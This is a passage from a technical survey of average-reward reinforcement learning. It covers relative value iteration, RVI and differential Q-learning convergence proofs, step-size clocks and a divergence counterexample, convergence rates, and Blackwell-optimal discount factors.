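Yu and Heidt prove that, with probability 1, the estimated gains converge to the best gains from every state, and that after some finite time every policy the algorithm produces is gain-optimal. The proof requires the algorithm to keep sampling every relevant action in every state, which a lone robot on the hill couldn't do. The proof also doesn't show how to tell when the policies have become optimal.

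A gain-optimal policy can still lose a lot of reward before reaching its final class. In one of Yu and Heidt's examples, an agent has to leave a three-state loop by a particular exit. The direct route to the exit gives a reward of −K, while a route that is one step longer gives a reward of 2. The gain is 1 on both routes, but the algorithm selects the quickest one and so loses K + 2 in reward, however large K is.

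Two extensions address this. The first uses the estimated gains to approximately solve the full pair of equations. It subtracts the gain from each reward and runs undiscounted Q-learning until the agent reaches a class it should stay in. If staying in a class and leaving it are about equally good, the extension adds a small penalty for staying. This keeps learning stable, much as Bertsekas and Yu's small extra cost per step does in shortest path problems.

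The second extension aims for bias-optimal policies. It first estimates the best bias by discounted Q-learning on rewards with the gain subtracted. It then chooses among nearly equal actions by running the main algorithm again, penalizing the agent at every step by the estimated bias of its current state. This resolves the tie in Lee and Ryu's four-state example, where an agent at s₂ could put off a reward of 1 forever. The best bias at s₂ is 1, so the agent now receives a penalty of 1 for each step it stays there, whereas the penalty soon falls to zero if it moves on.

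Yu and Heidt tested the three algorithms on 100 randomly generated multichain MDPs with 20 to 147 states. In 77 of them, the best gain depended on the starting state. The main algorithm's policies levelled off within 0.01 of the best gain from about 96% of states. The second extension came close, and the first did slightly worse. But the main algorithm's policies often earned much less before settling into a recurrent class, averaging about −1,380 over that period in one MDP. Both extensions stayed close to a bias-optimal policy in almost every case.

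Yu and Heidt describe these results as preliminary. In the experiments, the algorithms updated every state and action in turn, for up to 750,000 rounds, so the tests don't show how well an agent would explore an environment where it can't go back. Yu and Heidt suggest that an agent could learn the transition graph as it explores, but leave this to future work.

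## Which learning algorithms converge for average reward?

In a task that goes on forever, each sweep of undiscounted value iteration eventually adds about g, the best gain, to every value, so the values usually never converge. The differences between states' values can still converge, and a greedy policy depends only on those differences. Algorithms for average reward therefore subtract the same number from every value as they go. Whether they converge depends on how they choose that number, how the environment's states are connected, and how they count time.

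### Relative value iteration

In 1963 D. J. White proposed relative value iteration, which picks a reference state and, after each sweep, subtracts that state's new value from every state's value. This keeps the reference state's value at 0, and the subtracted number is an estimate of the gain.

The machine earns 1 per step while it runs, breaks with probability 0.1 and costs 4 to repair. With the working state as the reference and all values starting at zero, the first sweep gives 1 for the working state and −4 for the broken one. Subtracting the working state's value from both gives the broken state a relative value of −5. The next three sweeps give −4.5, −4.55 and −4.545. The number subtracted in each of the four sweeps is 1, 0.5, 0.55 and 0.545. The exact relative value is −50/11, and the exact average reward per step is 6/11.

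A program can use the changes a sweep makes before the subtraction to decide when to stop. If the smallest change in any state is m and the largest is M, the best gain lies between m and M, and the greedy policy's gain is at least m. The proof uses the same cancelling sum that showed why the optimality equation determines the best gain. With the broken state at −4.5, a sweep changes the two values by 0.55 and 0.5, so the best gain lies between 0.5 and 0.55. The difference M − m, called the span residual below, is the span seminorm of TV − V, and it bounds how far the greedy policy's gain can fall below the best gain.

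### Cycles and their cure

Subtraction alone doesn't always work. Suppose two states lead to each other, with a reward of 1 for leaving state 1 and 0 for leaving state 2. The gain is 1/2. A sweep computes

(TV)(1) = 1 + V(2), (TV)(2) = V(1),

so the difference d = V(1) − V(2) becomes 1 − d. Starting from zero it goes 1, 0, 1, 0 for ever. With state 2 as the reference, the subtracted number alternates between 0 and 1 and never reaches 1/2. The trouble is that the agent's position is periodic: it is in state 1 on every second step, so the best total over n steps depends on whether n is odd or even.

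The cure is to move only part of the way to the new values. If each update averages the old values and the new ones half and half, the difference becomes

d/2 + (1 − d)/2 = 1/2,

which is correct after one sweep. With a weight α on the new values, the error in d is multiplied by 1 − 2α each time, so any α strictly between 0 and 1 works. The averaged update is the same as an ordinary sweep in an MDP where the agent stays put with probability 1 − α at each step and rewards are α times as large. An agent that sometimes pauses can't keep to a strict cycle.

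Paul Schweitzer's 1971 version of relative value iteration includes this step. *On Convergence of Average-Reward Q-Learning in Weakly Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Wan, Yu and Sutton, 2024) gives the algorithm for action values and cites Loren Platzman's 1977 proof that it converges whenever the best gain is the same from every state.

### When does a sweep shrink the span?

Value iteration for average reward has its own version of the contraction proof, in which the span seminorm replaces the sup norm. Let u = V − W be the difference between two guesses. In a state s, let a be the best action according to V. As in the discounted proof,

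(TV)(s) − (TW)(s) ≤ Σ P(s′ | s, a) u(s′).

In another state t, let b be the best action according to W. Then

(TV)(t) − (TW)(t) ≥ Σ P(s′ | t, b) u(s′).

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels the probability that the two distributions over next states share. Define their overlap as the sum, over next states, of the smaller of the two probabilities. The remaining difference is at most (1 − overlap) times the span of u, so a sweep is a contraction in the span if every two state-action pairs have a possible next state in common. The contraction factor is 1 minus the smallest overlap.

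For the machine, running leads to the working state with probability 0.9 and repairing always leads there, so the overlap is 0.9 and the factor is 0.1, which is why the error fell tenfold with each sweep. In the two-state cycle, the overlap is 0 and the error does not shrink. After half-and-half averaging, each state leads to itself or the other with probability 1/2 each, so the overlap is 1 and one sweep removes the whole error.

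Most MDPs have pairs with no common next state, but several sweeps together may still contract. With averaging, enough sweeps always contract in a unichain MDP. Suppose two agents start in different states and follow any plans. Averaging means that each agent may pause, so the set of states it might be in never shrinks. As long as the two sets don't overlap, at least one must grow at every step. Otherwise each agent could stay in its set forever, and a single policy that combined their choices would have two recurrent classes, which is impossible in a unichain MDP. With n states, the sets must overlap within n − 1 steps, so n − 1 sweeps together are a contraction.

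In a weakly communicating MDP, a sweep may not shrink the span of the difference between two guesses. In the two-room example where staying in either room gives a reward of 2, the guesses (0, 0) and (0, 1) both solve the optimality equation. A sweep adds 2 to every entry of both, so the span of their difference stays at 1. Relative value iteration still converges in this example, but its limit depends on the starting guess.

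### Two forms of Q-learning

Both of the main learning algorithms for average reward modify Q-learning by subtracting an estimate of the gain from each reward. Jinane Abounadi, Dimitri Bertsekas and Vivek Borkar introduced RVI Q-learning in 2001. After taking action a in state s, receiving r and arriving in s′, the agent makes the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r − f(Q) + max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ].

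Here f(Q) is a single number that the agent computes from its current table. It can be the entry for one fixed state-action pair, the largest entry, the smallest or the average.

Yi Wan, Abhishek Naik and Richard Sutton introduced differential Q-learning in 2021. It keeps a separate estimate R̄ of the gain and computes the error

δ = r − R̄ + max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

It then adds αδ to Q(s, a) and ηαδ to R̄, where η is a positive constant. The user does not have to choose a reference pair. Every change in R̄ is η times a change in some entry of Q, so R̄ always equals η times the sum of all the entries, plus a constant fixed at the start. Differential Q-learning is therefore RVI Q-learning with this expression as f.

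Subtracting f(Q) from each reward keeps the estimates from drifting without bound. Adding the same constant to every entry of Q leaves max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) unchanged, so ordinary Q-learning at γ = 1 does not correct the table's overall level. If f(Q) rises with that level, then when the entries are too high, the update subtracts too much from each reward and the entries come back down.

In the earlier example of a single state with one action and a reward of 1, the undiscounted value grows without limit. RVI Q-learning with f(Q) = Q adds α(1 − Q) to Q at every step, so Q settles at 1. Differential Q-learning with η = 0.1, and with Q and R̄ both starting at zero, settles at R̄ = 1 and Q = 10.

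Schweitzer's own choice of f wouldn't work here. He subtracts the change that a sweep would make at the reference pair, and adding a constant to every entry doesn't affect that change. This is harmless without noise, but with random samples the overall level of the entries could drift.

### Proving that the estimates stay bounded

The contraction argument for discounted Q-learning doesn't apply to RVI Q-learning, whose map can increase the largest difference between two Q-tables. Suppose f(Q) is one reference entry, and two tables differ by +1 everywhere except at that entry, where they differ by −1. For a state-action pair that leads to a state with a difference of +1, the new entries can differ by 1 − (−1) = 2.

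Abounadi and colleagues instead followed a smooth path that the noisy estimates track on average, given by the differential equation

dQ/dt = TQ − Q − f(Q).

To show that the estimates stay bounded, they used a criterion that Borkar and Sean Meyn published in 2000. Very far from the origin, rewards are negligible next to the entries of Q, so the equation can be simplified by dropping them. Under the criterion, the estimates stay bounded if every path of the simplified equation converges stably to zero.

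Their convergence theorem covered unichain MDPs with some state that is recurrent under every policy. Wan, Naik and Sutton required only that h be unique up to a constant. In 2024, Wan, Yu and Sutton dropped that condition and covered all weakly communicating MDPs. These MDPs may have many solutions, but the set of solutions is unbounded only in the direction that adds the same constant to every entry. When rewards are set to zero, the only solutions are constant vectors, and f rules out all of them except zero.

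For a weakly communicating MDP, Wan and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, f(Q) converges to the best gain and Q converges to a connected, bounded set of solutions. From some finite time on, every greedy policy is optimal. Suppose staying gives a reward of 1 in both rooms, moving gives 0, and f(Q) is the value of moving out of room A. Then f(Q) must converge to 1, so the value of staying in B must converge to 2, but the value of staying in A can be anything from 1 to 3. The estimates ended inside the predicted set in all 40 runs of 20,000 steps, which were split between the two algorithms and between these rooms and a version with an entrance state.

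According to *On Convergence of Average-Reward Off-Policy Control Algorithms in Weakly Communicating MDPs* (2022), weakly communicating MDPs are the most general class in which some algorithm can always identify an optimal policy from a single unbroken stream of experience.

The earlier proofs had a gap. Yu, Wan and Sutton (2024), in *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, point out that Borkar and Meyn had proved their criterion only for synchronous algorithms, which update every entry at once. Borkar and Meyn had asserted the version for one-at-a-time updates without an explicit proof, and Abounadi and colleagues relied on that assertion. Wan, Naik and Sutton tried to prove it in their 2021 papers, but their argument was wrong. Shalabh Bhatnagar's later stability theorem could fill part of the gap when rewards are bounded. Yu and colleagues filled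 the gap with a proof that also allows more general noise, so the published theorems hold.

### Actions that take time

The extra generality matters for semi-Markov decision processes, in which an action can take a random length of time. These processes arise when an agent chooses among whole routines. An assembly robot, for example, might choose between grasping, moving and placing a part instead of setting the force on each joint thousands of times. The gain is then reward per unit of time, so a routine that earns 6 in three minutes is no better than one that earns 2 in one minute.

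Yu, Wan and Sutton (2025), in *Average-reward reinforcement learning in semi-Markov decision processes via relative value iteration*, handle this by dividing the temporal difference by the action's estimated duration T(s, a):

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ (r + max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)) / T(s, a) − f(Q) ].

The agent is still learning the durations when it makes its early updates, so those updates are biased. The stability proof therefore has to allow for a bias that fades over time. The algorithm converges in weakly communicating semi-Markov processes in the same sense as before. Yu and Heidt's multichain algorithm builds on this result.

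The 2025 paper also loosens the requirements on f. Earlier theorems needed f(Q) to rise by a fixed multiple of c when c is added to every entry of Q. Now f(Q) only has to increase strictly with c and be unbounded above and below as c varies, along with some regularity conditions. For example, a designer who knows that the best gain lies between 0 and 1 can make f steeper outside that range, so that the algorithm corrects implausible estimates more strongly.

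Estimates that converge to a set of solutions might never settle on one of them. They could keep drifting along the set ever more slowly, which would be hard to distinguish in a plot from convergence to a single solution. Yu and colleagues prove that the estimates do settle if the step sizes shrink fast enough, though the solution they reach depends on chance. For an ordinary MDP with a single entry as f(Q), step sizes of 1/(An) suffice when A is above 6, where n is the number of updates to the entry being changed. The frequencies of these updates must also stabilise quickly enough, as they do when the agent's behaviour eventually follows a fixed random pattern that keeps visiting every pair.

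Such small steps make learning slow. With A = 7, an error that one full-sized update would remove is still more than a tenth of its original size after a million updates. The greedy policies become optimal either way, so a designer who only wants a good policy has little reason to accept slower learning in exchange for a single limit.

### Which clock sets the step size?

All of these proofs for updating one entry at a time assume that an entry's step size depends on how many times the agent has updated that entry. Antrobius and Zhang (2026) call this a local clock in *On the Divergence of Differential Temporal Difference Learning without Local Clocks*. With a global clock, the step size depends only on the total number of steps so far. For example, a state first visited at step 100 gets the first and largest step size under a local clock, but the hundredth step size under a global clock.

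The proofs for average reward also require the agent to update all entries with comparable frequency, whereas discounted Q-learning only needs to update each entry infinitely often. Local clocks even out the remaining differences, so every entry receives about the same total amount of updating over time.

In practice almost everyone uses a global clock, including Wan, Naik and Sutton in their own experiments. Blaser, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Almost Sure Convergence of Differential Temporal Difference Learning*, add that a local clock often isn't possible with function approximation, because the agent sees only some features of a state and can't count visits to it.

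The sharpest results concern differential TD, which estimates the bias of a fixed policy instead of looking for the best one. It keeps a value v(s) for each state and an estimate J of the gain. After each step it computes

δ = r − J + v(s′) − v(s),

then adds αδ to v(s) and ηαδ to J. If the agent follows one policy while evaluating another, it also multiplies both changes by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for the action taken. This is called off-policy learning.

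Let x be the list of errors in v, P the transition matrix of the policy under evaluation, I the identity matrix and E a matrix of ones. J rises by η for each unit that the values gain in total, so with a local clock the errors follow, on average,

dx/dt = −(I − P + ηE)x.

With a global clock, states that the agent visits more often also move faster:

dx/dt = −D(I − P + ηE)x,

where D is a diagonal matrix of visit frequencies. In either case the errors die out if every eigenvalue of the matrix after the minus sign has a positive real part. Such a matrix is called positive stable.

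In discounted learning the matrix is I − γP. In each row, the diagonal entry exceeds the sum of the absolute values of the other entries by 1 − γ, so by Gershgorin's circle theorem every eigenvalue has a positive real part. Multiplying by D scales each row by a positive number, so the diagonal entry still exceeds that sum and the eigenvalues' real parts stay positive.

At γ = 1 the margin is zero, and I − P has an eigenvalue of 0 for errors that are the same in every state. The term ηE removes that eigenvalue, but it also adds η to every entry in the row, including the many that were zero. With 25 states and a certain move to a different state, the diagonal entry is 1 + η and the absolute values of the others add up to 1 + 22η (for η below 1). The matrix is still positive stable, but the reason no longer guarantees that it stays so when its rows are multiplied by positive numbers. Such scaling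 can make a positive stable matrix lose that property. For example, the matrix with rows (−1, 2) and (−2, 3) has both eigenvalues equal to 1, but quadrupling its first row gives eigenvalues with a real part of −1/2. Matrices that remain positive stable under every such scaling are called D-stable, and characterizing them is an old problem in linear algebra that is unsolved for matrices larger than four by four.

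Blaser and colleagues found cases where the structure of differential TD avoids the problem. If the agent evaluates the policy it is following, a global clock works for every η. P leaves the visit frequencies in D unchanged, so D(I − P) does not change the sum of the errors. The sum therefore shrinks at rate η regardless of the individual errors. As it goes to zero, D(I − P) evens out the errors, and equal errors that add up to zero must all be zero.

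Off-policy, the algorithm provably converges if η is small enough. This is because D(I − P) has one zero eigenvalue, and the rest have positive real parts. Raising η slightly above zero makes the zero eigenvalue's real part positive and barely changes the others. The theorem doesn't specify how small η must be. For the n-step version, with n large enough that every state can reach every other in exactly n steps, convergence is guaranteed for η up to twice the smallest n-step transition probability. This limit is often much lower than necessary. In a five-by-five grid with n = 3, it is zero, but the algorithm converged for a wide range of η. A third condition allows any η, but it requires the n-step transition probabilities into each state to add up to 1, as they do in a random walk around a ring.

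### A counterexample with 25 states

Antrobius and Zhang show that the restriction on η can't simply be dropped, using an example with a normal state, 23 failure states and a recovery state. Under the policy being evaluated, the system usually stays normal. Occasionally it enters a random failure state, then goes to recovery and back to normal. Under its actual behaviour, the agent spends 1/550 of the time in each of the failure states and the recovery state, and the remaining 96% in the normal state. All rewards are zero.

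The 23 failure states are interchangeable, so most of the 25 eigenvalues are harmless. Writing t for 550η, the other three are positive stable exactly when

(t + 3)(3t + 3) > 24t,

which simplifies to (t − 1)(t − 3) > 0. The errors therefore die out if η is below 1/550 or above 3/550, and grow in between. With a local clock they die out for every η.

The instability occurs because J affects the values of the failure states only after a delay, so it overcorrects. J depends on the sum of all the values, and the 23 failure states contribute the most to that sum. But a change in J mainly changes the value of the normal state, because the agent is nearly always there. That change affects the failure states only through the recovery state, and by then J has moved too far.

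At η = 2/550, in the middle of the bad range, the estimates oscillated with growing size in all ten runs under a global clock. Antrobius and Zhang also ran the algorithm for a billion steps on either side of each threshold, starting from estimates of size 1 (the square root of the sum of their squares):

| 550η | Prediction | Size at the halfway point | Size at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | errors shrink | 2.500 | 1.575 |
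| 1.15 | errors grow | 2.647 | 3.645 |
| 2.70 | errors grow | 3.375 | 3.803 |
| 3.30 | errors shrink | 2.035 | 0.980 |

Antrobius and Zhang prove that the differential equation is unstable. No one has yet proved that the algorithm itself diverges with probability 1, although the runs leave little doubt about its behaviour. It is also unclear how often this happens in practice. They searched for counterexamples at random, found none and had to build this one by hand. They leave differential Q-learning with a global clock as an open problem, which is harder because its update contains a maximum. For now, a designer who uses a global clock off-policy has a guarantee only for small η or special transition probabilities, and can't assume that because one η works, a larger or smaller one will too.

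### How fast do they converge?

Until recently, the known convergence rates for average-reward Q-learning, summarized by Kar and colleagues, depended heavily on whether the span contracts. Mario Bravo and Roberto Cominetti used only the fact that the operator is non-expansive, and showed that the expected residual shrinks about as fast as n^(−1/6) after n updates if the noise has bounded variance. In RVI Q-learning the noise can grow with the estimates, which makes the rate slightly slower than n^(−1/10). Analyses that assume a contraction in the span or a similar seminorm reach n^(−1/2). Halving the guaranteed error takes four times as many updates at n^(−1/2), 64 times as many at n^(−1/6), and more than 1,000 times as many at n^(−1/10).

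Kar and colleagues get the faster rate without a contraction by using a weaker property called linear regularity. It requires the distance from any guess to the nearest solution to be at most a constant κ times the change that one application of the operator makes to the guess. Every contraction with factor γ has this property, with κ = 1/(1−γ). So does the map that sends x to −x, which is not a contraction. The earlier task of waiting at a cost of 1 or leaving at a cost of 5 lacks it. For example, a sweep changes a guess of 100 by only 1, although the solution is 105 away.

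In weakly communicating MDPs, large errors can't go undetected in this way. If one state's value is far too high compared with another's, there must be a large discrepancy somewhere along the route from the second to the first, because the agent can make that trip in a limited expected time.

The proof compares RVI Q-learning with a hypothetical version that subtracts the true optimal gain, which makes its operator non-expansive in the sup norm. On the same samples, the two versions' Q-tables differ only by a constant added to every entry, so their span residuals are equal. For any non-expansive map, partial updates without noise eventually make the residual small, and under linear regularity a small residual implies a small distance from a solution. Over a long enough block of updates, that distance falls by a factor of about seven. Noise adds an error in each block, but later blocks shrink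 it.

The mean squared span residual is at most a constant divided by n, so the residual shrinks like n^(−1/2), the same rate as with a contraction. The greedy policy's expected loss in average reward shrinks faster, like 1/n. Since there are finitely many deterministic policies, each loses either nothing or at least some minimum amount Δ. The loss is also at most the residual, so it is at most the squared residual divided by Δ.

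The constants are enormous. With rewards between 0 and 1, the bound on the loss grows with K⁶(1 + D)²/Δ. D is roughly the longest expected time the agent needs to get from one state to another under the quickest policy, and K is at least (1 + 3D)(1 + 1/Δ). For D = 10 and Δ = 0.1, K is at least 341 and K⁶ is over 10¹⁵. The theorem describes the shape of the loss curve for a given MDP, but it can't be used to choose how many updates to run. It doesn't beat the known lower limit of about 1/ε² samples for a loss of ε, which applies to the hardest MDPs, where Δ can be as small as ε.

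The full 1/n rate requires step sizes based on K, which is rarely known. Step sizes that shrink like n^(−0.9) don't depend on K, but the loss then shrinks only like n^(−0.9). The theorem also covers only synchronous learning, in which a simulator provides a fresh sample for every state-action pair at each update.

Anchored iteration, which Benjamin Halpern devised in 1967 for non-expansive maps in general, offers another way to deal with the missing contraction. Instead of averaging each new guess with the previous one, it averages with the very first:

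Vₖ = V₀/(k + 1) + (k/(k + 1)) TVₖ₋₁.

In the two-state cycle, starting from zero, the difference between the states goes 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on. It converges to 1/2, with an error of at most 1/(2(k + 1)) after k steps, so anchoring also keeps the difference from oscillating forever. Kar and colleagues cite a method that combines anchoring with a sampling scheme and finds a policy within ε of the best gain. The number of samples it needs grows with the square of the span of the optimal values, but the designer doesn't have to know that span in advance.

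## Is a discount factor close to one as good as none?

The contraction proof works for every γ below 1, however close. A designer who wants the highest average reward could therefore run a discounted algorithm with γ at 0.99 or 0.999 instead of a special average-reward method. Grand-Clément and Petrik note that many existing approaches do this. In a finite MDP, the resulting policy has the highest average reward if γ is high enough, but the threshold depends on rewards and transition probabilities that a learning agent doesn't know.

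### Gain first, bias second

Split each reward into the policy's gain and the reward's difference from it. The discounted gains add up to g/(1−γ). The discounted differences add up to something close to the bias, which is the same sum without discounting. So for any stationary policy π,

Vπ(s) = gπ(s)/(1−γ) + hπ(s) + e(s, γ),

where the remainder e goes to zero as γ approaches 1. Blackwell published this expansion in 1962, and Solms (2021), in *Comparing Discounted and Average-Cost Markov Decision Processes*, works through a derivation. The first two terms are often accurate well before the limit. For the machine that earns 1 per step and costs 4 to repair, they give 5.868 from the working state at γ = 0.9, and the true value is 5.872. At γ = 0.99 the error is below 0.001.

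As γ approaches one, the first term grows without limit and the others don't. An agent with γ close enough to one therefore ranks policies by gain and uses the bias only to break ties. Suppose one policy's gain is higher by 0.01 but its bias is lower by 10. That policy ranks higher once 0.01/(1−γ) exceeds 10, or roughly when γ exceeds 0.999. At γ = 0.99, the policy with the lower gain still looks better by about 9.

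The large first term also causes a problem when values are approximated. In an example from *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, the average reward is 7, which adds 700 to every state's value at γ = 0.99. A 1% approximation error is then about 7, which may be larger than the differences in value between actions.

Policies with the same gain and bias can still have different discounted values. An agent that collects a single reward of 1 has a gain of 0 and a bias of 1 whether it collects the reward now or one step later, but the discounted values are 1 and γ. The difference, 1−γ, is part of the remainder. *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (Boone and Tuynman, 2025) defines a hierarchy of biases that separates such policies. Each new order is the bias the policy would have if its reward in every state were minus the bias of the previous order. At the next order, the value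 is −1 for collecting the reward now and −2 for collecting it one step later, because the agent then spends two steps in states with a bias of 1.

Arthur Veinott introduced the matching optimality criteria in 1969. A policy is n-discount optimal if its shortfall in value relative to any other policy, divided by (1−γ)ⁿ, goes to zero as γ approaches 1. With n = −1 the policy has the best gain, and with n = 0 it has the best bias as well. Higher orders are more selective, but Dewanto and Gallagher report that in an MDP with |S| states, a policy that is |S|-discount optimal is n-discount optimal for every n.

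### Why the ranking settles

A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor sufficiently close to 1. Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite MDP has such a policy. The proof needs only the Bellman equation of a fixed policy, which in matrix form is

(I − γPπ)Vπ = rπ.

Cramer's rule, a standard formula for solving linear equations, gives each entry of Vπ as a ratio of two determinants, both of which are polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values from the same state is therefore also a ratio of polynomials, so it is zero either for every γ or for only finitely many.

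A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies and states. There is a largest discount factor below 1, γ̄, at which the values of two policies from the same state cross. No two policies change order above γ̄. Some deterministic policy is optimal at any given γ above γ̄, and it stays optimal as γ increases towards 1. By the same argument, the range from 0 to 1 splits into finitely many intervals, each with one policy that is optimal throughout. The two-loop example has two intervals, which meet at γ = 0.841.

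The expansion implies that a Blackwell-optimal policy has the best gain and, among policies with that gain, the best bias. A policy can meet both conditions without being Blackwell optimal, as the agent that collects its reward one step late does.

The proof can fail for objectives other than the expected return. In a robust MDP, the transition probabilities may be anything in a given set, and the agent chooses its policy for the worst case. *Beyond discounted returns* (2023) contains a robust MDP in which the worst-case values of two actions cross infinitely often as γ approaches 1, so neither action is better for every γ close enough to 1. Grand-Clément and Petrik avoid this by requiring the set to have finitely many corners, as a polygon does.

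If an agent also cares about risk, its best action in a given state may change over time, because discounting shrinks later rewards and so makes the agent less sensitive to risk as time passes. The agent then has infinitely many policies to compare. Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*, describe a weaker result that holds if every transition has a positive probability. For each step n, once the discount factor is close enough to 1, repeating the best discounted policy's rule for step n forever gives the best risk-adjusted average.

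### The Blackwell discount factor

By Blackwell's theorem, some policy is optimal for every γ close enough to 1. Such a policy is called Blackwell optimal. A program that solves the problem at a single γ may still return a different policy that ties with it there. Grand-Clément and Petrik therefore define the Blackwell discount factor as the smallest number above which every discounted-optimal policy is Blackwell optimal. This differs from the threshold suggested by the classical definition, above which one particular Blackwell-optimal policy stays optimal.

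In an example of theirs, an agent chooses once among three actions. Action 1 pays 1 immediately. Action 2 pays 6 after one step and then costs 8 a step later. Action 3 pays 8/3 after one step and then costs 16/9. Their discounted values are

1, 6γ − 8γ² and (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ².

Action 2 is best when γ is between 1/4 and 1/2. From 1/2 upward no action beats action 1, so the classical threshold is 1/2. But at γ = 3/4 action 3 ties with action 1, both with a value of exactly 1, so a program that solves the problem there may return action 3, whose undiscounted total is only 8/9. The Blackwell discount factor is therefore 3/4. In the two-loop example, both thresholds are about 0.841.

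Trying several discount factors can't establish that the ranking of policies will stay the same as the factor gets closer to one. Grand-Clément and Petrik show that, for any finite list of intervals of discount factors, there is an MDP with two actions whose optimal action alternates from one interval to the next. A policy might be optimal from 0.9 to 0.999 but not at 0.9999.

### How close to 1 is close enough?

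If all rewards and probabilities are rational numbers, Grand-Clément and Petrik can bound the Blackwell discount factor without solving the MDP. They clear the fractions from the difference between two policies' values, which leaves a polynomial in γ with integer coefficients. One of its roots is always γ = 1. The last point where the policies cross is another root. Two different roots of an integer polynomial can't be arbitrarily close together, and a theorem from 1979 gives a minimum distance based on the polynomial's degree N and the total size L of its coefficients:

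η = 1 / (2N^(N/2+2) (L+1)^N).

Any γ from 1−η upward is therefore high enough. With |S| states, N is 2|S| − 1, and L grows exponentially with |S|. The two loops have nine states, a largest reward of 2 and no randomness, so η is about 10⁻¹³². Ordinary floating-point arithmetic rounds the resulting γ to exactly 1.

In October 2026, Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues published a much better bound in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*. They compare only policies that differ in a single state. This is enough because any policy that isn't optimal can be improved by changing its action in one state, which is also why policy iteration works. The resulting polynomials have about half the degree and much smaller coefficients.

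They also replace γ with the interest rate ρ, where γ = 1/(1+ρ), so that they need to keep roots away from 0 instead of 1. At the junction of the two loops, going right is better when 2γ⁴ > 1, or equivalently when

1 − 4ρ − 6ρ² − 4ρ³ − ρ⁴ > 0.

Every coefficient after the first has absolute value at most 6. For ρ below 1, the subtracted terms therefore add up to less than 6(ρ + ρ² + …) = 6ρ/(1−ρ), which is at most 1 when ρ ≤ 1/7. So the inequality holds for every ρ up to 1/7, and going right is better for every γ from 0.875 upward.

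To cover every MDP of a given size, Allamigeon and colleagues bound the coefficients in general. With n states, integer rewards no larger than W in size and transition probabilities that are all multiples of 1/M, the threshold satisfies

ρ ≥ 1 / (4W Mⁿ⁻¹ B),

where B is the number of ways to choose half of n + 1 items, rounded down. For the two loops this gives:

| Source of the threshold | Sufficient γ | Effective horizon |
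|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | just above 0.841 | about 6.3 steps |
| Allamigeon and colleagues | about 0.9995 | about 2,000 steps |
| Grand-Clément and Petrik | about 1 − 10⁻¹³² | about 10¹³² steps |

Randomness makes the bound worse, as does measuring the probabilities more precisely. For the two-state machine with breakdown probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5, M is 10 and the bound requires a horizon of about 480 steps. If the designer finds that the first probability is 0.101, M becomes 1,000 and the required horizon rises to about 48,000 steps, even though the probability has changed by only 0.001.

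Some MDPs do need a γ this extreme. In one from Allamigeon and colleagues, an agent can rest for a reward of 0 or take a reward of −1 to try for a prize of 1 per step for ever. With n states, reaching the prize takes n−1 successful steps in a row, each with probability 1/M, and any failure sends the agent back to the start. Trying has a gain of 1, compared with 0 for resting. But with M = 10 and only six states, a discounted agent rests for ever unless γ is above about 0.99999, and each extra state adds another 9 to that threshold.

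Finding a policy with the best gain is much easier without randomness. Allamigeon and colleagues cite a 1996 result by Uri Zwick and Mike Paterson that a horizon of 8Wn³ steps is enough. With n = 30 states and W = 2, that is 432,000 steps, compared with about 2.4 billion under the general bound for Blackwell optimality.

How much computation such discount factors require depends on the algorithm. The guaranteed number of sweeps in value iteration grows with the effective horizon and is impractically large at Grand-Clément and Petrik's bound. The running time of interior-point methods for linear programming depends instead on the number of digits in γ. That number grows only polynomially with the size of the MDP's description, so Grand-Clément and Petrik obtain a polynomial-time algorithm for Blackwell-optimal policies, provided the rewards and transition probabilities are known exactly.

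### Settling for nearly the best average

A designer who accepts a small loss in average reward can use a much lower γ. Suppose the best gain g is the same from every state, as in any weakly communicating MDP. Let h solve the average-reward optimality equation, shifted so that its largest entry is 0, and let H be its span. Start discounted value iteration from the guess

U = g/(1−γ) + h.

The sweep multiplies h by γ. Since h is never positive, the result is at least what the optimality equation gives, so TU ≥ U. Later sweeps therefore never produce values below U, and the optimal discounted value is at least g/(1−γ) − H in every state.

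The other half of the argument, from Naik and colleagues, is that a policy's gain equals (1−γ) times the average of its discounted values, weighted by how often it visits each state. A discounted-optimal policy therefore has a gain of at least g − (1−γ)H, and setting γ = 1 − ε/H limits the loss to ε. In the two loops, H is 3.2 and the left loop earns 0.2 less per step, so the discounted-optimal policy must choose the right loop for any γ above 0.9375.

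Zurek and Chen turned a reduction of this kind into a learning method for weakly communicating MDPs. The method draws samples from a simulator that can start in any state. According to Kar and colleagues, the number of samples it needs is proportional to the number of states times the number of actions times H/ε², up to logarithmic factors. No method can do better in the worst case.

Zurek and Chen also studied general MDPs, where H alone can't determine γ. Suppose a robot on a hilltop can safely collect 1 sample per step, or 2 per step at a crumbling edge. At the edge it has a 0.001 chance per step of falling into a ravine, where it collects nothing for ever. The safe policy is best in the long run, and its bias is 0 everywhere, so H = 0. But an agent with γ below about 0.999 works at the edge until it falls. To choose γ, the designer also needs to know how long a policy can take, on average,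 to reach states it never leaves, which here is about 1,000 steps.

Choosing γ from H requires knowing H or an upper limit on it. Kar and colleagues describe a Q-learning method by Jin and colleagues that adapts the discount factor as it learns, so it needs no prior knowledge of H or the environment's other parameters. It has guarantees for a finite number of samples. The anchored method described earlier is another option when H is unknown.

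### Knowing when to stop

The Blackwell discount factor can also jump when the rewards change slightly, which is a problem for an agent that has to estimate them. Suppose the right loop gives a reward of 1 + x instead of 2. If x = 0, both loops average 0.2 per step, and left is better at every γ because its reward comes sooner. If x is slightly above zero, right has the higher average, but only an agent with γ above (1 + x)^(−1/4) prefers it. For x = 0.001, that threshold is about 0.99975. As x shrinks to zero, the Blackwell discount factor rises towards 1, but at x = 0 it drops to 0.

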